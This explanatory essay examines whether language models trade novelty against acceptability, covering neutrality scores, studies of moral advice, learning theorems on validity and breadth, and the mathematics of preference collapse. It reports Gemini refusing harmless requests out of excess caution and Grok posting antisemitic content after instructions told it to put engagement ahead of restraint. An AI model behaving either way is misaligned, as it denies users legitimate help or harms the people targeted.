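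Anthropic has published a test of political neutrality that gives a model pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing political positions and checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent (The Decoder, *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*). Newer models have since replaced both.

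A high score on this test is weak evidence of commitment, because a model could earn it by arguing forcefully for whichever side the user asks for, or by giving both sides the same bland paragraph. The Decoder also reports that Claude's neutrality comes from both system prompts and training that rewards neutral answers.

So the noncommitment persists as a default that two large developers have chosen and published. But these policies don't explain the article's second complaint, that ChatGPT contributed nothing *novel* to controversial discussions. A model could offer a new argument about Mars without taking a side, so a rule of neutrality doesn't forbid it. Chomsky and colleagues treat the lack of a verdict and the lack of new ideas as one failure, but only the first is company policy.

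### When models do give moral advice

Many people ask models for a verdict on a personal dilemma. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o respond to 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. A sample of 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

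The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only hedge, since hedging makes for poor advice. It is weaker evidence that the advice was right, because the ratings measured how much moral expertise members of the public saw in it, and they may have rated it higher for a warm tone or thoroughness. The ratings also did not measure novelty, and an answer can please nearly everyone by saying what they already think.

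A better test of moral judgement is whether it stays the same when the question changes in irrelevant ways. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of Americans. In the first study, 285 people and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. When weighing harms against benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

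Their second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet, which is the opposite advice. People did not show this bias. A further study with everyday dilemmas from Reddit found the same two biases in the models.

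Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If so, the training that makes a model's answers acceptable also made some of its moral advice less coherent. Among the studies of advice, this finding best supports Chomsky and colleagues, because a judgement that reverses with the wording can't rest on a principle. But the models Cheung and colleagues tested are now out of date, and different fine-tuning might remove the biases.

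Advice can also be too uniform. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model gave fairly consistent verdicts when asked again, though the models often disagreed with one another. But people generally consult only one chatbot for advice. If a million people take the same kind of quarrel to the same model, most of them will probably get the same verdict, with much less disagreement than if each had asked a friend.

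### Two later failures

Overgeneration and undergeneration cover nearly every way a model's outputs can go wrong, so almost any later failure will seem to confirm the pattern, and more examples prove little. Examining the cause of the failures is more useful, because Chomsky and colleagues claimed that developers have only crude restrictions available.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. It made similar mistakes with the founders of the United States. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and on 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the mistakes in a blog post.

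Raghavan gave two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

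Google comes close to admitting both failures here, and Gemini was trained far more carefully than Tay. The example also shows that variety can itself cause an error, since the diversity Google wanted made the output less accurate. The restriction was crude in the way the article describes, because Gemini applied it where the context ruled it out. The ban on pictures of people was cruder still, and Google did not begin to lift it until late August.

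But the example doesn't show that a better result was impossible. A request for football players leaves ethnicity open, while one for German soldiers of 1943 mostly settles it. Telling these requests apart takes some knowledge of history, which language models have plenty of, but no moral principle. Raghavan described the missing distinction as an oversight, and more testing would probably have caught it.

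Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, failed in the other direction. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the line as the posts spread.

xAI's own explanation, published on 12 July, put the blame elsewhere. It said that a software update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company tested the instructions separately and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According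 to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

Tay and Grok both imitated hostile users on the same social network for about 16 hours. Tay had no preference training to override, but Grok was a modern model with extensive post-training, and by xAI's account a few sentences of instructions were enough to undo its restraint. That makes the restraint look shallow, as Chomsky and colleagues would expect. But the underlying model was the same before, during and after those 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the model, and fixed it by removing the old code. If that account is right, the posts came from particular instructions and are poor evidence of a limit built into every language model.

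## Is the trade-off mathematically unavoidable?

Failures like Tay's and Grok's can't show that every model must fail, but a proof could. Since 2024, computer scientists have proved theorems about programs that learn from examples and must then produce something new. Under very general conditions, such a program can eventually produce only new, permitted output. If its output must also cover the whole range of what is permitted, the task is often impossible for a program that learns only from permitted examples. It becomes possible when the program is also given examples labelled as not permitted.

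### A game about an unknown set

The theorems concern a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A learner plays against an adversary, and both know a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The adversary secretly picks one language, K, from the list and reveals its strings one at a time. It may choose any order, but every string in K must appear eventually. After each string, the learner must name a string that belongs to K and has not yet appeared. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it doesn't know which language is K, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

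K stands for everything a model may acceptably say, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements, and the revealed strings stand for its training data. The learner may not repeat a revealed string, so its output must be novel relative to the training data.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single learner can succeed on every countable list, whatever the adversary does. This was surprising because Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that a harder task, identifying K, is impossible for most interesting lists. It is impossible even for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

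Generation is easier because the learner can make cautious guesses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before. K eventually joins this chain and stays in it. The learner names strings from the last candidate in the chain, which by then lies inside K, so its guesses are right. But the last candidate may keep shrinking as more examples arrive, and the guesses then come from an ever thinner part of K. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program could succeed at generating English in this game by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2", and so on.

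Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore distinguished validity, which means producing only permitted strings, from breadth, which means producing a wide range of them. They compared their learner's early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse. They left open whether another learner could avoid both.

Breadth is closer to diversity than to novelty. If novelty only means absence from the training data, their theorem shows that a learner can always combine it with validity in the end. However, the learner may have to give up diversity.

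### One forbidden number

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example, slightly simplified here. The strings are the whole numbers from 1 upwards. One candidate set contains all of them, and for each number there is another candidate that leaves out only that number. So at most one number is forbidden, and the learner doesn't know which one, if any.

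A cautious learner could name only numbers larger than any it has seen. If 51 is forbidden, this learner can't name it once a number above 51 has appeared, so its guesses are eventually always valid. But if it has seen 2, 5, 1 and 9, it won't name 3, 4, 6, 7 or 8, although at least four of those five are permitted. The adversary can ensure that there are always gaps like these by showing some larger numbers before it fills in the smaller ones.

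A learner could treat every unseen number as permitted. If no number is forbidden, it is valid and fully broad from the start. If 51 is forbidden, it can always name 51, because no permitted example can rule that number out.

To see whether a cleverer learner could do better, call the set of strings that a learner would produce if the examples stopped its repertoire. A learner has validity and exact breadth if, from some point on, its repertoire is always exactly the unseen part of K. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no learner can achieve this on every candidate in the example. The argument goes roughly as follows:

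1. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, leaving out 1. If it went on like this forever, K would be every number except 1. A learner that succeeds in every case must therefore drop 1 from its repertoire at some point, say after it has seen 50.
2. The adversary then shows 1, which was permitted all along. It leaves out 51 and continues with 52, 53 and 54. By the same reasoning, the learner must eventually drop 51.
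3. The adversary shows 51, leaves out another number that it has not yet shown, and repeats the trick forever.

Every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all numbers. But the learner has wrongly dropped a permitted number infinitely many times, so its repertoire never settles on K. From permitted examples alone, the learner can't tell whether a number that hasn't appeared is forbidden or will appear later.

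A single label can identify the correct candidate. If someone tells the learner that 51 is not permitted, only one candidate remains, and the learner can safely name every other unseen number. The bold learner would succeed in every case if each forbidden number eventually appeared with such a label. When no number is forbidden, the bold learner receives no label and needs none, because its repertoire is correct from the start.

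### Which lists allow breadth

Angluin had already worked out when a learner can identify K. Each language on the list needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside the language fully contains. Once all those strings have appeared, the learner can guess that language without the risk that K is a smaller language inside it. In the number example, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a candidate that leaves out some other number.

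Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that when K is not identifiable, no learner in a large class can combine validity with exact breadth. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do. They also found that the task is no easier when the examples arrive as random samples instead of in an order picked by an adversary. In a second paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they removed the restriction to a class of learners and proved that, for any countable list, validity and exact breadth are possible together if and only if K is identifiable.

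A learner that misses even one string out of infinitely many fails exact breadth. Approximate breadth is a weaker standard that lets the learner miss any finite number of strings. The cautious learner in the number example fails exact breadth but meets this weaker standard, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the largest it has seen.

But approximate breadth is impossible for some simple lists. Charikar and Pabbaraju give one that contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of everything from that integer upwards. A learner that has seen nothing below −40 can't tell whether −41 is permitted. If it wrongly stops at −40, it misses infinitely many permitted numbers, and if it wrongly continues, its repertoire contains infinitely many forbidden ones. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that approximate breadth is also impossible for the regular languages.

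They also considered learners whose repertoire must eventually stop changing, as a model's does when its developer finishes training it. The cautious learner does not meet this requirement, because its repertoire changes whenever a new largest number appears. For learners that do meet it, approximate breadth is just as hard to achieve as exact breadth.

The impossibility results apply to any rule for getting from examples to outputs, including rules that no computer could carry out, so a person who had only permitted examples and the same list would face the same problem. A more restricted list can help, and every finite list allows identification. The universal grammar that Chomsky believes people are born with would restrict the list for grammar, but it wouldn't help anyone work out which statements are true or which jokes are cruel.

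### What a negative example adds

Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that validity and exact breadth are possible together for every countable list if the learner sees strings from outside K, labelled as such, along with strings from inside it.

The proof builds on a result by Gold. In the basic method, the learner chooses the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Suppose K is tenth on the list. Any earlier candidate that differs from K either lacks a permitted string or contains a forbidden one. When that string appears with its label, the learner crosses the candidate off. After a finite number of steps it reaches K, which no label will ever contradict.

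Without negative labels, the method gets stuck on any earlier candidate that contains all of K plus other strings, because every permitted string fits it. Linguists say that such a candidate "overgenerates". Only a string labeled as forbidden can rule it out.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical evidence for the value of post-training with human feedback. A base model learns from text that people chose to write, which is roughly a set of positive examples. A rater who marks an output as bad provides something like a negative example. If the comparison holds, feedback could widen a model's range as well as restrain it, because a learner with examples of what is forbidden has less reason to avoid everything nearby. Charikar and Pabbaraju make a similar comparison with RLHF. They studied a learner that can ask, at each step, whether a string of its choice belongs to K. On some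 lists, these questions let the learner succeed after a fixed number of examples, when no fixed number would be enough without them.

But the theorem assumes correct labels that eventually cover every string. One difference is that preference data are usually relative. If a rater prefers 60 to 51, 51 may be forbidden, or both may be permitted and the rater may just like 60 more. Both may also be forbidden, with 60 the better of the two. Enough comparisons could rank all the numbers without showing where the permitted ones end. A developer who also asks raters to mark unacceptable outputs gets closer to the labels in the theorem.

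Raters also make mistakes. Gold's method crosses off a candidate at the first contradiction, so one wrong label can eliminate K permanently. Taking a majority vote of several raters helps if their mistakes are independent. When each of three raters is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. A majority vote helps much less if the raters share a prejudice, because they tend to make the same mistake.

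The number of judgements is also finite, so the model has to generalise from them. This again raises the concern that a learned ranking is least reliable for the most novel outputs.

The most serious difference is probably that users disagree, so there may be no single K to learn. Suppose a hundred groups of readers each object to a different number. A model that offends nobody must avoid all hundred numbers, even though each group objects to only one. More accurate labels would not solve this, because the disagreement is real and not a labeling error.

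### How much can a valid learner cover?

Exact and approximate breadth are pass-or-fail standards, but a learner that fails them would still be useful if it covered most of K. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei therefore measure breadth by density. They put the strings of K in a fixed order, for example from most to least important, and measure the share of the first n strings that the learner ever names. The density is the value this share approaches as n grows, or the lowest value it keeps returning to if it doesn't approach a single value. A learner that names only the multiples of 4 has a density of one quarter if K is all the whole numbers, and one half if K is the even numbers.

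Validity and breadth are compatible when breadth is measured by density. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, describe their earlier proof that a learner can be eventually valid and reach a density of at least one half on every countable list. No learner can guarantee more. As Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) explain in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, so the two may end up dividing the strings of K between them.

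The guarantee covers everything the learner names over an endless game in which it never stops learning. Users of a released model care more about what it could produce if learning stopped now. Mehrotra and colleagues report weaker results for this second kind of density. On every countable list, a learner can keep returning to a density close to 1, but no learner can guarantee on every such list that its density stays above some positive level.

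Bad training data make the problem harder. Mehrotra and colleagues let the adversary leave out permitted strings and add forbidden ones. Valid generation alone remains possible for every countable list if and only if the fraction of bad examples falls towards zero. Text from the web probably doesn't meet that condition, because errors keep appearing in it. Density is even harder to preserve, since on some lists infinitely many bad examples can prevent it, however rare those examples are. Mehrotra and colleagues restored it by also requiring the examples to arrive roughly in order from easy to hard.

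A learner can also have a high density and still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei describe a learner that covers all the whole numbers except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. It misses only about 200 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1. But the gaps keep growing, and when k is 1,000 the learner misses 1,001 numbers in a row. If neighbouring numbers stand for similar texts, as nearby embeddings do, each gap is a kind of text that the learner never writes.

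Kleinberg and Wei therefore looked at the share of every large stretch of K that a learner covers. They proved that on some countable lists, every eventually valid learner must leave arbitrarily large stretches nearly empty. Other lists, with a simpler structure, allow the best possible coverage everywhere. When the strings are points in two or more dimensions, gaps can be unavoidable even if the list contains only one language. The learner then knows K from the start, so those gaps come from the geometry and the rules of the game rather than from doubt about what is permitted.

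Accepting some errors does not always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues studied learners that may keep making errors forever, but only in a limited fraction of steps. For every error rate above zero and every density up to one half, they constructed a collection of languages on which a learner can achieve exactly that error rate and density. On that collection, no learner can achieve a lower error rate, and none can achieve a higher density, however many errors it makes. On another collection, a learner can be eventually valid with a density of zero, and allowing any amount of error does not raise the density.

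So tolerating falsehoods does not always increase variety. But these collections are all uncountable, meaning that even an endless list could not include all their languages. There are only countably many computer programs, so every such collection contains languages whose strings no program could list. It is hard to say what such a collection would correspond to in practice.

### A limit on novelty and quality

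Varshney (2019), in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, had earlier studied novelty and quality directly. Varshney led the work on Chef Watson, an IBM program that invents recipes. According to the University of Illinois, he aimed to find limits for creativity like those that thermodynamics set for energy systems. The limits would apply to people as well as machines.

Varshney defines creativity much as psychologists usually do, with a knowledgeable group judging novelty and quality. He measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new work changes the statistical distribution of existing works. He expresses this change as a relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

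Suppose a cookbook contains nine soups and someone adds a cake. The share of soups drops from 100% to 90%, which gives a relative entropy of about 0.15 bits. If the book had contained 99 soups, adding the cake would have given less than a tenth of that, and adding another soup would have given zero if all soups count as alike. Varshney found that the maturity of a field directly affects the limit, which may be because a single addition can change a large body of work less than a small one.

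Varshney's theorem gives the most novelty a creator can achieve at a given level of quality. The curve resembles one from information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given average use of a resource, such as transmitter power. He extended the result to audiences with different tastes and to cases where the creator has to estimate quality from samples.

A small example shows how such a curve works. A cook has three recipes, with scores out of ten for novelty and quality:

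| Recipe | Novelty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 9 |
| Unusual | 5 | 7 |
| Bizarre | 9 | 2 |

If the average quality must be at least 9, the cook can serve only the plain recipe, and the novelty is 1. If 7 is enough, the cook can serve the unusual recipe, which raises the novelty to 5. If 6 is enough, serving the bizarre recipe one time in five and the unusual one the rest of the time gives an average novelty of 5.8. But if the cook found a recipe that scored 9 on both, the trade-off in this example would disappear. The steepness of the curve depends on what is available in the field, which is an empirical question, not a mathematical one.

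A creator can also fall short of the curve. A cook who serves only the plain recipe to diners who would accept an average quality of 7 could be much more novel and still satisfy them. This affects how to read experiments that cite the theorem. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) presents a method for making language models more original. It reports a test in which a model was asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the originality and usefulness ratings of its answers had a correlation of −0.49. The paper treats the loss of usefulness under its method as an expected result of the trade-off that Varshney described.

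The correlation shows that the more original answers tended to be less useful. It doesn't show that the model was already at the limit, so both qualities might have had room to improve. The answers' overall range of originality, surprise and usefulness was 15.2 per cent larger with the researchers' method, but a difference of that size could well be due to chance (p = 0.18).

### Infinite sets and finite models

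A result "in the limit" doesn't bound how many examples a learner may need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a list containing only two languages, one with all strings and the other with all strings of even length. A learner can eventually identify K, but no fixed number of examples guarantees it, because the adversary can keep showing even-length strings indefinitely. A learner that is certain to succeed in the limit might therefore need more text than people will ever write.

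An impossibility in the limit may also matter very little in practice. The bold learner in the number example fails because the infinite set of numbers it can produce may contain one forbidden number. Few users would complain about a learner that made only that one mistake, and Charikar and Pabbaraju note that a learner could do this by going through all the numbers in turn.

The definitions also fit real language models badly. A language model typically gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 it could in principle write almost anything. By the strict definition, such a model is always broad and never valid. The theorems are also mostly about which outputs are possible, while users notice how often outputs appear. A model that suggested the pan rack 9,999 times in 10,000 would count as just as broad as one that varied its answers.

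A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, does deal with frequencies and finite data. It concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true or occur in the data. Under certain assumptions, the rate of hallucination is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration, minus one over the square root of the number of examples. If a fifth of the facts appear only once among a million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.9 per cent of the time. This minimum falls as miscalibration rises, so a less well calibrated model may hallucinate less.

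The language-generation theorems don't allow for degrees of acceptability. A string is either in K or outside it, so a slightly tactless joke and a serious libel count as the same kind of error. Most developers would accept many such jokes to prevent one libel. Varshney's quality scores allow degrees, but a model could meet a minimum average quality and still produce the libel if enough of its other answers were excellent.

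Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much of K a learner must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate. An answer would come closer to the choice developers face, though every hallucination would still count as equally bad.

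## What does preference training do to the range of outputs?

In practice, the usual way of training on preferences tends to narrow a model's range, although the theorems about labelled examples give some reason to hope that feedback from raters will widen it. The narrowing comes partly from the data, which reflect what raters like; partly from the objective, the quantity that developers set the training to maximise; and partly from the optimisation, the process of adjusting the model to maximise that quantity. The objective is the best place to start, because its ideal solution is a short formula that shows how a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model.

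### From judgements to a formula

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually interpret these choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer y a number r(y), called its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

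The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer the first answer 60 times in 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Developers train the reward model to produce numbers that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This step discards a lot of information. A 60 to 40 split gives the same gap whether every rater slightly prefers the first answer, 60 per cent love it and the rest hate it, or the raters could barely tell the two answers apart and were partly guessing.

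The developers then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability given by the model it started from, usually one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The KL term is a relative entropy, the same kind of measure that Varshney used for novelty. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the new model produces, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

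To find the best probabilities, suppose that training has already reached them. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another can then bring no gain, so the quantity r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is used here because the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that this is the only maximum.

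In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the preferences are evidence that updates it. On that reading, β sets how many times the evidence is counted. At β = 1, a split of 60 to 40 multiplies the odds between two answers by 1.5. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, as if ten independent surveys had found the same split.

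DPO has the same optimum but skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward as β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

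All of this describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. Real training runs stop early, and a network can't set the probability of each answer independently.

### A small majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer the first by 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the model then gives that answer about 98 per cent of the time.

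That value of β is not unusually low, since *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose one between 0.01 and 0.1. Slocum and colleagues prove that, when there are two possible answers, the optimal model gives each one in proportion to its share of the raters' preferences raised to the power 1/β. If raters split 80 to 20 and β is 0.1, the less popular answer appears about once in a million tries. If β is 0.01, even a split of 52 to 48 would make the favourite appear more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

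Jiancong Xiao and colleagues had described the same effect in 2024 and called it preference collapse. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, a later paper on the same problem, they found that training with a KL penalty tends to amplify common, majority-style responses.

Even with the penalty, an answer can become so rare, say one in a million tries, that no user would notice it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but its argument shows only that every answer keeps some probability if it had some to begin with.

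A larger β would preserve more variety but also allow more bad answers. Each pair in the table consists of two answers that the starting model gave equally often, and the table shows how often the optimum gives the less popular one. In the first pair, both answers are good. In the second, one answer contains a subtle error that many raters miss. In the third, one answer is nonsense.

| β | Good answer, preferred by 40% | Subtle error, preferred by 30% | Nonsense, preferred by 1% |
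|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.02% | practically 0 |

The objective treats an answer that only a minority of raters prefer much as it treats a mistake that raters often miss. A developer who lowers β far enough to remove the mistake also removes most of the minority's preferred answer. Lowering β therefore makes the model more acceptable but less varied, at least when ratings are the only information available to distinguish the two.

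Slocum and colleagues accept that some sharpening is useful. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed with one another 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. Sharpening helps with such error in the same way as a majority vote of raters does.

Slocum and colleagues address this by weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately. The penalty equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy part penalises answers that are improbable under the starting model, and the entropy part rewards the new model for spreading its probability widely. They keep β as the weight on the cross-entropy and give the entropy its own weight, here called λ. The share of raters who prefer an answer is then raised to the power 1/λ, and π_ref to the power β/λ.

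When λ equals β, this is ordinary preference training. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and λ is 1, the trained model matches the raters' 60 to 40 preference. If λ is instead 0.2 and β is 0.1, it gives the answer most raters prefer about 88 per cent of the time.

The effect resembles a higher temperature, except that it applies to whole texts. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so a long text soon has a large chance of containing a bad token. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. In the examples they print, the DPO version wrote twice about a Dr Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more, but one broke down into non-words and scraps of code. With λ at twice β, the doctors and relatives varied and the text stayed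 mostly readable. Quality still fell when λ was high, and the best results came from values between β and 1.

Slocum and colleagues object that a single weight, the one on the KL penalty, has to control both how varied the model's outputs are and how close the model stays to its starting point. They attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty itself, which is slightly misleading because removing it would reduce diversity further.

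### Equally good answers keep their old odds

The previous examples all involve answers with different rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also considers answers with the same reward, which are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. If two answers have equal rewards, the factor exp(r(y)/β) cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. A model that initially gives one correct answer nine times as often as another will still do so at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

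Lowering β therefore can't make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward, but it does magnify any small difference in reward. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the relative odds of two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity is built into the objective, so a better optimisation method would only reach the narrow result more reliably. They also reject a popular remedy, which is to replace the reverse KL divergence in the objective above with the forward form. The two forms differ because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. When people fit one distribution to another, the reverse form tends to settle on one peak, while the forward form tends to spread over several. GX-Chen and colleagues found that under common settings both forms specify a narrow target, and that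 the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), however, argue that researchers have overlooked alternative divergences as a remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Two answers end up equally likely when r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) is the same for both, so they give rare good answers a bonus that makes up the difference. If one good answer was nine times as likely as another, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, at β = 0.1. The new optimum spreads probability evenly over all the good answers. In their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, this increased diversity without reducing quality. The method needs a rule for which answers are good enough to receive the bonus, and such a rule is much harder to write for poems than for arithmetic.

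### Frequent answers get larger updates

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace the problem to maximising average reward itself. When a model learns from its own samples, frequent answers influence each update more than rare ones.

Suppose a model gives one good answer 50 per cent of the time, another good answer 30 per cent and a bad answer 20 per cent. Good answers earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both good answers beat it by 0.2. Sinha and colleagues derive an equation in which the push towards each answer is this advantage multiplied by the answer's current probability, so the push is 0.10 for the first good answer and 0.06 for the second. The first gains more probability although it is no better, and the wider gap makes the next pushes more unequal.

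Sinha and colleagues say the collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal, but it requires some answers to be worse than others. If every answer earned the same reward, none would beat the average and nothing would change. They also derived their equation without a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues found that with one, the best solution keeps the odds between two equally good answers the same as before training, so the penalty works against the collapse. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, but they say developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

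Their own solution is to divide each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, which cancels the advantage that frequent answers have. The model then ends up giving answers in proportion to their rewards. They estimate the probability by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. In a test on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard method settled on one region, while the modified version found all four.

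This would be harder to apply to open-ended writing. Two stories almost never match word for word, so without a rule for treating different wordings as the same story, every story in a group would have a count of one and the correction would do nothing. Giving answers in proportion to reward also requires a fixed zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model does not provide. Rewards of 2 and 1 would give shares of 67 and 33 per cent. Adding 10 to both would change the shares to 52 and 48 per cent, even though the raters' preferences would be the same.

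### Raters who prefer the familiar

Even a perfect objective would reproduce any biases in the ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that one of these, typicality bias, is a major cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, so raters may prefer familiar wording when two answers are equally good.

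Zhang, Yu and colleagues model it by assuming that the reward is an answer's true quality plus α ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. The starting model's probability stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

If several answers have the same quality, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and α/β is 4. The optimum raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. The third answer nearly disappears, even though the raters thought its quality was equal to that of the others.

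The size of the effect depends on the objective as well as the data. The result above assumes an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1. With the same raters but a β of 1, the probabilities of the three answers would be about 57, 28 and 16 per cent. If the raters had no bias, α would be zero and training would not change the probabilities.

Preference training can increase variety in that case. Suppose the starting model gave these three answers only 20, 12 and 8 per cent of the time and wrote nonsense the other 60 per cent. Training on unbiased ratings would remove the nonsense and restore the probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so ten samples would on average contain more distinct good ideas than before. The theory of negative examples gives reason to hope for roughly this result.

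To measure the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one large base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation of the typicality differences between paired answers, its odds of scoring higher for helpfulness were 1.42 to 1.47 times what they would be if the two were equally typical.

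This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Helpfulness also depends on clarity, completeness and tone, so even among answers matched on correctness, raters may prefer typical text because it is clearer.

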